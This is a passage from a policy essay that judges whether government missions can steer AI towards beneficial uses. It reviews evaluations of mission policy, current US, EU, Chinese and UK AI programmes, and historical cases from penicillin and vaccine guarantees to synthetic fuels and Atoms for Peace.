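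The critics seem to have the stronger argument here, though their objection applies more to some AI goals than to others. Getting every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders is a bit like a moon landing, because people know roughly what to do and can check whether it has been done. Nobody has a proven method for keeping superintelligent AI under human control, so the comparison doesn't fit that goal.

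Atkinson, who runs a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects in *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?* that missions divert innovation policy from economic growth towards social causes such as cleaner oceans. Mazzucato maintains that growth and social goals needn't conflict, because public research spending draws in private investment. Atkinson prefers missions that serve both, such as finding cheaper ways to build houses, and suggests policymakers check whether the problem deserves scarce money, whether innovation policy is the best tool for it, and whether the promised economic benefits are real. The second check is useful for AI risk too, since restricting access to a model may cost less than a research programme.

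### What the evaluations measured

Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic evidence in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, a chapter of the same book. They searched for papers with any empirical data about missions and found 28, covering 49 missions. They classed 29 missions as ongoing, 16 as successes and 4 as failures, which makes 80% of the finished missions successes.

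That figure is weak evidence of how well missions work. The team judged success from the descriptions in the papers, most of which relied on interviews with people involved in the mission. None of the papers included a cost-benefit analysis or considered other uses of the money. Only about half of the missions had a deadline, and the people in charge extended at least four of those deadlines. Researchers are also more likely to study missions that survived and went well. Batbaatar and colleagues conclude that the true success rate is unknown.

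The critics' case studies have the opposite bias. All three of the book's detailed histories are of missions that failed, and Sandström is an author of both the review and the list of seven reasons. Neither collection can show how often missions succeed.

Batbaatar and colleagues noticed that missions based on technology or agriculture succeeded more often than social or ecological ones. If that pattern holds, a mission to build an AI tool would be more likely to succeed than one to change how schools teach. But technical missions fail too. The Metroliner programme was failing to establish high-speed passenger rail in the United States while NASA was preparing to land on the moon.

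In *Monitoring and evaluation of mission-oriented innovation policies*, Larrue, Tõnurist and Jonason (2024) explain that missions are hard to evaluate because each combines many policies at different levels of government and its boundaries keep shifting, so the usual methods can't isolate what it added. They propose tracking a mission's design as it develops and scoring how ready it is to deliver. This could help managers improve a mission, but it wouldn't show a funder what would have happened without the mission. Supporting the third premise, that money and rules change the direction of AI, requires knowing that.

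The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, is more sympathetic to missions. Its *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* counts 241 active missions and says they haven't had time to prove themselves. It replies to Henrekson and colleagues that traditional pro-market arguments, such as the charge that missions are too top-down, don't fit how missions work in practice. But it also makes serious criticisms of them.

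One problem is "mission-washing", in which officials call an ordinary programme a mission because the word is fashionable. Batbaatar and colleagues found that most of their 49 cases didn't meet the OECD's definition of a mission, which requires measurable, ambitious and time-bound targets. One mission's goal was to "establish a vital and innovative biotechnology landscape", which is too vague for anyone to show that it wasn't met.

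Many missions also never extend beyond the research ministry. The OECD studied about 100 missions to cut greenhouse gas emissions and found that science and innovation authorities ran most of them, almost entirely with research budgets. These missions supported new technology but struggled to involve the ministries that write the rules and pay for installing it. The OECD recommends shared budgets across ministries and more use of public procurement. Without such measures, a defensive AI tool could become a working prototype that no water company uses.

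### AI missions in late 2026

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a large US AI programme, by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. Its goal, according to the Department of Energy (2026), is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department is building a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratories, datasets and AI systems for work on energy, basic science and national security.

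In February 2026 the department published a more specific list of 26 challenges (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). The list has grown to 33 because other agencies have joined. *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (GovCIO Media) reports a total of more than 15 agencies and roughly $5 billion in research investment.

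The department's own grants are smaller. It offered $293 million to research teams in March, MeriTalk reports. In October it announced $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Technology companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pledged contributions worth about eight times the March funding, mostly in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The companies may benefit, since thousands of scientists could come to depend on their products.

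Genesis has a deadline, but its main goal is hard to measure because scientific "impact" has no obvious unit. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* recommends that the department choose challenges with quantifiable outcomes and that Congress insist on concrete goals.

It's also unclear how much the mission adds to American science overall. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) has reported criticism that the administration was undercutting Genesis by proposing a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science, cancelling billions of dollars in grants and firing scientists. Other reports said that the office of Darío Gil, who directs the mission, was diverting research funds to it. Gil disputes this, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If the reports are right, some of the money Genesis spends would otherwise have gone to other research.

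Most of the achievements the Department of Energy has advertised so far are inputs, such as the 297 projects in the Genesis Mission's first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). That is reasonable for a mission that chose its first projects in July, but it means nobody can yet say whether Genesis has made science faster.

The executive order requires cybersecurity standards for the platform and vetting of outside collaborators, which make theft and misuse less likely. But it doesn't set a level of ability at which developers would have to stop or add safeguards, and the mission aims to make AI better at research in general. The Department of Energy now says it aims to harness "Super Intelligence" and speaks of a global race. Five of the participating sites belong to the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. "AI for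 science" already did badly on Sandberg's list of conditions, and adding weapons work makes it a worse fit.

The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, is closer to a list of sectors than to a mission. It covers healthcare, pharmaceuticals, energy, manufacturing, farming, defence and several others, and directs around €1 billion from existing EU programmes towards AI adoption. Its measures include AI-assisted screening centres in healthcare and models tailored to manufacturing. European companies were already adopting AI, so greater use in these sectors wouldn't show that the strategy had worked. A separate law, the AI Act, bans some uses and requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

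China's "AI Plus" guidelines, which the State Council issued in August 2025, cover science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation, leaving out very little of the economy. The plan has no single budget, and ministries and local governments are expected to use public funds and procurement to carry it out. The main target is for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This is easier to measure than the Genesis goal, but it tracks how many people use AI rather than whether they benefit. The guidelines also call for protection against opaque models, false answers and discrimination, which are mostly product failures rather than mass-scale dangers.

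Britain tried an AI mission earlier. Its 2017 industrial strategy made AI and data one of four grand challenges, and in 2018 the government announced a mission to use them to transform the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of chronic disease by 2030. It put £50 million into centres for AI in pathology and medical imaging, but dropped the industrial strategy in 2021, nine years before the mission's deadline. Some of the work continued under other names, and the EDITH breast-screening trial has a similar purpose. The checks on such tools cover accuracy and patients' data, not dangerous capabilities.

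All four programmes promote uses of AI, and none holds back a dangerous capability. Where limits exist, they come from separate laws or from rules about access. That may be the right arrangement, because people whose job is to promote a technology can be poor judges of when to restrain it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s. Congress split it up after critics complained that the two jobs conflicted, and gave responsibility for safety to a new regulator. The research side later became part of the Department of Energy, which now runs Genesis.

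## Programmes that redirected a technology

Some older programmes, unlike the AI missions of 2025 and 2026, have run long enough for researchers to estimate what would have happened without them. This section covers four cases: wartime medicine, vaccine purchases, solar power and the replacement of ozone-destroying chemicals. All four changed what people invented or how soon they could use it.

### Penicillin and wartime medicine

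In 1941 the US government created the Committee on Medical Research to solve soldiers' medical problems, such as malaria, infected wounds and the lack of oxygen at 40,000 feet. The committee took its priorities from the armed forces and asked universities, companies and hospitals for proposals, which panels of scientists graded. It also managed the work it funded, circulating progress reports, ending weak projects and paying for clinical trials.

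Its roughly 570 contracts cost about $400 million in 2024 dollars. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) compares this to the cost of four hours of military operations. The $400 million excludes much of the spending that made the research useful, such as what companies and other agencies spent on building factories.

Penicillin was the committee's most famous success. Alexander Fleming had discovered it in 1928 and an Oxford team had purified it, but in the summer of 1941 the United States did not have enough to treat one patient. By 1944 the country was producing enough for the military, and by 1945 enough for civilians too.

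The committee helped mostly by coordinating. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) describes a meeting at which three of the four drug companies the committee wanted to involve were non-committal about sharing information. The fourth, Merck, was willing but worried about antitrust law. The War Production Board later worked with 20 producers, and the government paid them their costs plus a profit. Even so, officials complained that companies were keeping their production methods to themselves.

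The committee expected chemists to synthesise penicillin before anyone could grow enough of the mould, and put much more research money into synthesis. Synthesis failed during the war, and the programme succeeded partly because it had backed both methods. The search for malaria drugs took over 20% of the budget and covered more than 14,000 compounds, but the military ended up using atabrine, which had been on sale since the early 1930s. The research showed that atabrine was safe enough and how to dose it.

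The ratio of disease deaths to injury deaths in the American military fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second. But the 1918 influenza pandemic inflated the first figure, so the comparison exaggerates what the research achieved.

Gross and Sampat have a better estimate of what the committee added. They compared medical subjects it funded with subjects it didn't, from 1930 to 1970. Among subjects that scientists had barely studied before the war, the funded ones produced 50–100% more publications a year in 1970 than before the war. Well-established subjects grew during the war but had returned to about their 1940 level by 1970. Drug categories in which the committee worked also gained one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories.

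The committee might have chosen subjects that were about to grow anyway, and drug-related research shows signs of earlier growth. But Gross and Sampat found no similar surge in the subjects that mattered to the military in the First World War, when there was no such funding. This makes it less likely that war alone explains the result. Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner penicillin arrived, but no American company was making it when the war began.

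Existing science seems to have been the most important condition. A flu vaccine was ready within about two years because researchers had already learned to isolate and grow the virus, while work on anthrax failed because the basic research was missing. The military was also certain to buy whatever worked.

### Paying for vaccines in advance

Once a company has built a factory to make vaccines for poor countries, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of production. A company that expects this may build too small a factory or none at all. In an advance market commitment, donors promise a good price before the company invests, and they pay only if somebody produces a suitable vaccine.

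*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the first such commitment, which began in 2009 with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts, and each received a share of the fund equal to the share it promised to supply of the 200 million doses needed every year. Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which entitled each of them to $225 million. They received it as a supplement of $3.50 on each of their early doses, on top of a price that they agreed to cap at $3.50. If the money had not been tied to capacity, a company with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund.

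By 2018 nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the vaccine. Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) reports that 67% of one-year-olds worldwide were getting it in 2024. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but this figure measures the effect of the vaccine, not of the guarantee.

Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, estimated what the guarantee added by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries introduced at around the same time without a guarantee. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcus. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual, since nobody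 knows when the pneumococcal vaccines would have arrived without the guarantee or at what price.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the scheme chose the wrong disease. It says that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund and cut their prices by only about 15% in a decade. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

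Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much. Under their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less.

Gavi, the international vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, commissioned evaluations that support parts of both arguments. The final one found no evidence that the guarantee sped up research on the vaccines already in development, but found that it increased supply and probably coverage, though demand might have been high anyway. Gavi's earlier *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* warned that other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization had also helped. The guarantee therefore probably got vaccines to many children sooner, but it worked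 because a product was almost ready, so it is weak evidence that such promises can produce an invention.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government combined purchase guarantees with direct funding when it launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The programme aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Officials backed six vaccines based on three technologies and promised to buy doses of any that regulators authorised. They also paid for large trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues) gives an official budget of $18 billion, though some officials have put the spending at $26–30 billion.

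D'Souza and colleagues give an example of how purchase guarantees can be an expensive way to attract companies that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose two companies would each have to spend $1 billion on a vaccine, and one has a 50% chance of success while the other has 10%. The second company needs a reward of $10 billion to break even. If the government has to offer both the same reward, it can expect to pay $6 billion. Covering both companies' costs with grants would take $2 billion. But grants reward companies for trying, so some may take the money for projects they don't believe in. They therefore favour a mixture of grants and purchase guarantees.

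Pfizer and Moderna finished their trials in ten months, and four of the six vaccines eventually won approval in the United States. Manufacturing was slower, with 63 million doses delivered by the end of January 2021.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The programme's chief scientist told WGCU (2021) that Pfizer wanted no money upfront, only the assurance of a market if its vaccine worked. Moderna was smaller and would have found it harder to pay for large trials and factories. D'Souza and colleagues cite a model in which building factories early prevented $390 billion of harm in the United States, assuming it brought the doses forward by three months. That is more than 20 times the official budget. At that rate, even a gain of one week would have covered the cost.

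Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn't and Can't Do* (2022) argues that the programme made no scientific discoveries and was partly lucky. The programme expanded work that people already knew how to do, such as running trials and making vials, and its scientists were already extremely motivated. As with penicillin, most of the science was done before the programme began.

### Solar power and the learning curve

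Governments supported solar power for several reasons, including satellites, energy security after the oil crisis of 1973, and later climate change. Their most important instrument was paying people to buy panels that were still too expensive. This worked because solar panels follow a steep learning curve, meaning that their price falls as manufacturers gain experience. Each doubling of the total number ever made has cut the price by about 20%, so

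price after n doublings = starting price × 0.8<sup>n</sup>

After ten doublings, manufacturers have made 1,024 times as many panels, and the price has fallen to 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of its starting level.

The early doublings are cheap because few panels have been made. Each doubling takes twice as many panels as the last at about four-fifths of the price, so it costs about 1.6 times as much. The tenth costs almost 70 times as much as the first. One government can pay for the first few doublings, but the later ones need a mass market.

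The United States paid for many of the earliest solar panels, first for satellites and then through government purchases in the 1970s and 1980s. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed solar producers about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, for 20 years. Spain and Italy followed with generous payments, and Chinese manufacturers used state-backed loans to help build the factories that supplied this demand. By about 2012 Germany alone had committed more than €100 billion, and its electricity customers paid most of the cost.

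The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, and solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. Yet global fossil fuel use also reached a record that year. Cheap solar power has met much of the growth in electricity demand, which fits Donald's finding that clean subsidies alone are a poor way to cut emissions.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in price the subsidies caused, because lower prices also increase sales, and research would have brought some progress anyway. In a 2018 paper breaking down the costs of a solar panel, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key role, mostly by encouraging private research and larger factories. As a rough illustration of the time saved, if the total number of panels ever made grew by 40% a year with subsidies and 15% without them,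 it would double ten times in about 21 years instead of 50.

Solar power suited this approach because factories can make identical panels by the million and improve a little with each batch. Political luck also helped, because when one country cut its support, another usually took over.

### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

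DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It had the technical ability to develop substitutes all along, but they would have cost more, and without regulation few customers would have chosen them. DuPont resumed the search in 1986 as an international agreement became more likely.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 created a market for CFC substitutes by requiring rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. As substitutes improved, stricter limits became acceptable. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They allowed exceptions where no good substitute existed, such as asthma inhalers.

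The agreement also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries created a fund to help poorer ones switch. The fund has spent more than $4 billion, though companies and consumers paid other costs. The world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered by the original controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world without regulation, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This probably overstates what the Montreal Protocol prevented, because some countries would have acted alone as the damage became obvious. The Protocol also appears to have redirected research. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found that patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes increased after 1987 compared with those on similar chemicals.

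Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions later fell. Sandberg found that none of the technology bans in a broader survey had been watertight. Some of the substitutes were also powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. The policy still worked, because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs and several could profit from selling the substitutes.

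### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Sandberg's conditions for changing the order of technologies include a technical core to build on. The four cases suggest three more factors that may help: a measurable target, a guaranteed buyer, and few producers. The table applies them to AI, using "defence" to mean protection against attacks and outbreaks.

| Condition | AI for health | AI for education | AI for defence |
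|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Met for narrow tasks, such as finding tumours | Partly met, because tests capture only some of what pupils learn | Partly met, because officials can count repairs but not the attacks they prevented |
| Existing technical core | Met for reading scans, less so for finding new drugs | Met for explaining and marking, less clearly for lasting learning | Met for repairing code and screening DNA orders, but not for controlling superintelligence |
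| Guaranteed buyer | Met where a public health service commits to buying | Partly met, because public schools can buy but often have little to spend | Met for government systems, but not for most private utilities |
| Few producers | Met for leading general models, but not for medical products | Met for leading general models, but not for tutoring products | Met for leading general models, but not for security tools or open-weight models |

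AI that reads scans comes closest to the penicillin and vaccine cases. A health service could promise to buy any system that finds a given share of cancers without raising too many false alarms, and companies already know roughly how to build one. The main question is whether they would have built it without the promise. For education, a purchase guarantee would need a better target than the number of pupils who log in.

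For AI that finds software flaws, the missing condition is usually a buyer. A government could guarantee payment for each verified repair to a water company's software, much as donors paid for each dose of vaccine. It would have to define a repair carefully, or suppliers might fix thousands of trivial flaws and leave the dangerous ones.

Having few producers made CFCs easier to ban and penicillin production easier to coordinate, but it left Gavi with only two suppliers and little competition on price. Solar panels became cheap while many companies competed to make them. A funder who wants cheap defensive tools should probably want many suppliers, whereas a regulator who wants to limit a dangerous capability is better off with few.

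The solar strategy may transfer least well to AI. If schools bought more AI tutors, companies would learn something about tutoring, but much of the fall in the tutors' cost comes from better chips and general models, which are improving without help from schools. Much of the price cut would therefore happen without a subsidy.

The table omits another difference between AI and all four cases. A better coding model can also strengthen hackers, whereas making penicillin didn't strengthen bacteria in that way, although they did evolve resistance. Cheaper solar panels don't improve coal plants either. These programmes are therefore good evidence that money and rules can change the direction of technology, but they provide little evidence about whether favoured work on AI would also advance the danger.

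### Why famous successes are a poor sample

These cases are well known partly because they worked. Gross and Sampat note that calls for mission-oriented research often rely on a few successes, such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. D'Souza and colleagues wanted a more systematic list of American missions, but they began by asking a chatbot for important government projects and kept only those that cost more than $1 billion. That method will tend to miss forgotten programmes.

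The famous programmes also had unusual resources. In 2023 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $37 billion and Apollo $177 billion. Wartime medical research cost far less, but it was part of a war effort that could mobilise scientists and factories as peacetime governments rarely can. The Cancer Moonshot, whose name evokes Apollo, had $1.8 billion over seven years.

Warp Speed's urgency is also hard to copy. D'Souza and colleagues explain that people accept broken routines and unusual authority during an emergency because they expect both to end. The programme's exceptional arrangements lasted less than a year, and the government responded more slowly to new variants afterwards. A short emergency effort is poorly suited to AI, which may keep producing new dangers for decades.

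A programme can also meet every condition in the table and still fail. Concorde had a clear technical target, drew on decades of experience with jet engines, and involved only two main manufacturers. It had guaranteed buyers in the state-owned airlines of Britain and France, but almost no one else wanted one.

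## Programmes that failed or spread the danger

Concorde wasted public money, but it didn't give anyone a weapon. Some other programmes, by promoting a beneficial technology, also gave more people the means to cause harm. Setting milestones and funding competing approaches can limit the money lost on a failing project, but these measures may not stop a project that helps attackers, since it can do so while meeting every milestone.

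The American campaigns for a cancer cure and for synthetic fuel missed their targets, as did a Japanese project to build intelligent computers. The spread of civil nuclear technology and the growth of American biodefence achieved some of their sponsors' aims, but also gave more people access to dangerous materials and skills.

### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 Mary Lasker, a wealthy campaigner for medical research, paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to find a cure, and compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. The archived page *President Richard Nixon* recounts that in October the government turned the Army's biological warfare facility at Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre. Nixon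 signed the National Cancer Act that December and said that Congress would provide "whatever is necessary, for the conquest of cancer", according to the National Cancer Institute.

The deadline for a cancer cure was 1976, the 200th birthday of the United States. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) records several warnings that this was unrealistic. Sol Spiegelman, who ran a cancer research institute at Columbia University, said it was like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Many biologists wanted more work on prevention instead.

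There was no general cure for cancer by 1976, and there is still none. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, mainly because of smoking. By 2023 it had fallen 34% from that peak, averting about 4.8 million deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *2026 Cancer Facts and Figures* (2026).

Treatment explains only part of the improvement. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) reports a modelling estimate that prevention, screening and better treatment averted 5.94 million deaths from breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer between 1975 and 2020. Prevention and screening account for 80% of the total, and tobacco control alone accounts for 57%, or about 3.4 million deaths. The US campaign against smoking began seriously with the Surgeon General's report of 1964, seven years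 before the National Cancer Act, and relied heavily on taxes, warnings and advertising bans.

For breast cancer, by contrast, better treatment averted about three-quarters of a million deaths, and screening by mammogram about a quarter of a million. A better mammogram reader would therefore improve a method that works but has averted far fewer deaths than treatment.

The government kept spending most of its money on other work even after the value of prevention was clear. Henrekson and colleagues report that the National Cancer Institute's budget grew from $3.3 billion to $5.1 billion between 2000 and 2010, while the share for prevention fell from 11% to 7%. Prevention therefore received about $360 million in both years, and other work got the extra $1.8 billion. A public agency doesn't earn the higher markups that Acemoglu blamed for companies' neglect of prevention, yet its budget also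 favoured other work.

Defenders of the programme say its benefits came late. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* credits the Act with funding the cell and molecular biology behind modern treatments. Within ten years, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had found the first cancer-causing genes in human cells. By the Act's fiftieth anniversary, about a third of cancer patients were receiving some form of immunotherapy, which uses the immune system against tumours. Doctors could also cure more than half of metastatic melanoma cases, once among the deadliest cancers. In a statement reproduced by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who directed the National Cancer Institute from 1972 to 1976, also counted the discovery of cancer genes among the programme's most important legacies.

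Both sources have a stake in how the programme is judged, since Rauscher ran it and people from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital and research centre, helped design the Act. But the discoveries are real, and some of the gains came in unexpected areas. Research on tumour viruses, which took a large share of the early money, helped scientists identify HIV and later develop a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. It is much harder to know how many of these discoveries would have come from spending the same money on ordinary biology, which many of the Act's opponents wanted.

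The virus research also helped to create a safety problem that the medical programme's budget was not designed to address. It sped up work on moving genes between organisms, and in January 1973 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of doing this with viruses that cause tumours, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

The money did change what scientists worked on, so the third premise of the steering argument held. The fourth failed, because the main benefits came decades after the deadline. Pierotti (2017), in *The molecular understanding of cancer*, attributes the failure to limited knowledge, since researchers in 1971 still disagreed about whether viruses or exposure to outside agents caused cancer. A sponsor could have learned of this disagreement by asking them. Benno Schmidt, the banker who chaired the panel behind the Act,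 later said the need for basic research had been clear, but the politicians' speeches promised something quicker.

### Synthetic fuels

The American government's attempt to replace imported oil relied on better-understood science. Germany had made liquid fuel from coal during the Second World War. In 1980, after two oil price shocks, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which offered companies loans, loan guarantees and guaranteed prices to produce fuel from coal, oil shale and tar sands. The law set targets of 500,000 barrels a day of capacity by 1987 and 2 million by 1992 (Rothberg, 1983, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*). The Corporation could receive up to $88 billion over its lifetime.

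The 1987 target was unrealistic from the start. According to Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, a plant that made 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and employed perhaps 4,000 people. Nobody had built one. Meeting the target meant finding sites for ten of these plants, building them within seven years, and running untested technology at full capacity. By 1983, Rothberg thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

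Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and companies pulled out. After four years the Corporation had financed only two projects and faced charges of gross mismanagement, Time reported in *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984, and the Corporation closed on 18 April 1986, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. Crude oil fell to about $12 a barrel that year, close to its real price before the first oil shock, according to a Brookings Institution account quoted by the Institute for Energy Research.

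Taxpayers lost far less than $88 billion, partly because a price guarantee costs nothing until a plant produces fuel. The worst loss came from the Department of Energy's $1.5 billion loan guarantee for a coal gasification plant in North Dakota. The plant worked, but its owners abandoned it in 1985 because they couldn't make money from it without more help.

The programme could have cost much more if it had succeeded. Suppose the government had guaranteed producers $40 a barrel and the plants had reached 500,000 barrels a day. With oil at $35, the subsidy would have been $5 a barrel, or about $0.9 billion a year. At $12, it would have been $28 a barrel, or about $5.1 billion a year. Resources' *Synfuels* similarly suggests that the Corporation's bureaucratic delays may have been fortunate.

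Officials had analysed this risk five years before the law passed. The Synfuels Interagency Task Force's *Recommendations for a Synthetic Fuels Commercialization Program* (1975) includes a chapter, *Cost and Benefits of Alternative Programs*, that estimates the value to the country of three sizes of programme. All three had an expected loss, in 1975 dollars:

| Production by 1985 | Expected net benefit |
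|---|---|
| 350,000 barrels a day | −$1.65 billion |
| 1 million barrels a day | −$5.41 billion |
| 1.7 million barrels a day | −$10.96 billion |

These figures assume a 50% chance that the oil exporters' cartel would still be strong in 1985. The smallest programme would break even if that chance were about 75%, and the largest if it were closer to 90%. After the second price shock, in 1979, a member of Congress could reasonably have thought the cartel would last. That belief would have justified a small programme to find out which methods worked, but hardly a target of 2 million barrels a day. In *Synthetic Fuels* (1979), Joskow and Pindyck also warned that these fuels cost roughly twice as much as conventional ones. They asked why taxpayers should overrule energy companies that had looked at the same technology and declined to invest.

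The task force's better idea for protecting the country against an embargo was to store oil. It estimated that a reserve of 0.6 to 1 billion barrels would bring a net benefit of about $9 billion. The United States built a reserve, which held 587 million barrels when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy*, a history of energy modelling, explains that the reserve's main value lay in cushioning the first shock, but that officials left it untouched until January 1991. The delay shows that a sensible defence can fail the sixth premise if nobody uses it when it is needed.

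The synthetic fuels programme can be defended as insurance, which isn't wasted just because the disaster never happens. The government couldn't have known that oil would become cheap. Resources argues that abolishing the Corporation could prove unwise for this reason, and that the Corporation's real mistake was to aim for output instead of knowledge. One project in California showed that a power station could burn gas made from coal in an environmentally acceptable way. The insurance argument supports some spending, but not as much as Congress had in mind.

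The fourth premise failed again here, but this time the market erased the gain. Oil prices can rise or fall, whereas the cost of a given AI ability has mostly fallen, so funders of specialised AI tools would have less excuse for being surprised.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Fifth Generation project was an earlier government investment in AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 and spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on it over ten years. Officials wanted computers that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages. They hoped Japan would lead the next era of computing instead of following American designs.

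The project rested on one approach, logic programming. A programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "a robin is a bird" and "all birds have wings", and the computer works out what follows from them. The researchers designed special machines to carry out many steps of this reasoning at once. They aimed for at least 100 million steps a second and had roughly reached that speed by 1992.

Few people wanted the machines because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to run similar programs. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, a special machine that starts ten times faster loses its lead in less than seven years, before a ten-year project has finished. Companies had lent researchers to the project but declined to match the government's money, which was a warning that demand might be weak.

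The approach to AI also fell behind. It relied on rules written by hand, and human language has too many exceptions for that to work well. In 1990 researchers at IBM described a system that learned to translate from examples, using the records of Canada's bilingual parliament. Most of today's AI also learns from examples.

The project's defenders can point to the people it trained and to its research on parallel computing, in which many processors share a task. The project was right that parallel computing would matter, since modern AI depends on parallel chips, and nobody in 1982 could have been expected to predict ChatGPT. It also frightened other governments into spending more, including Britain, which started a £350 million computing programme in 1983.

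A sponsor didn't need to predict it, though. Ordinary chips were already known to be improving rapidly, and AI researchers had complained for years about how long it took to turn an expert's knowledge into rules. Officials could have funded several approaches and compared the special machines each year with the best computer on sale. The fourth premise failed here too, because general progress erased the head start, and it could do the same to a specialised system for code repair.

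### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over some uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and power generation. Eisenhower hoped that this would shrink the stock available for weapons and give the Soviet Union and the United States something to cooperate on. He also promised poorer countries a share in a technology that many people expected to transform the world.

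The programme that followed was mostly direct aid. Congress changed the law in 1954 so that the United States could share civil nuclear technology. The government declassified technical papers, trained foreign scientists in American laboratories, and offered up to $350,000 towards the cost of a research reactor. By the end of the decade it had agreements with about 40 countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, and became better known for its inspections.

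India was among the countries that gained most. About 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States between 1955 and 1974. Canada supplied CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor near Bombay that started up in 1960, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. A reactor of this kind turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb once separated from the used fuel. India built a separation plant in the 1960s, using a method that the United States had declassified and some design help from an American company.

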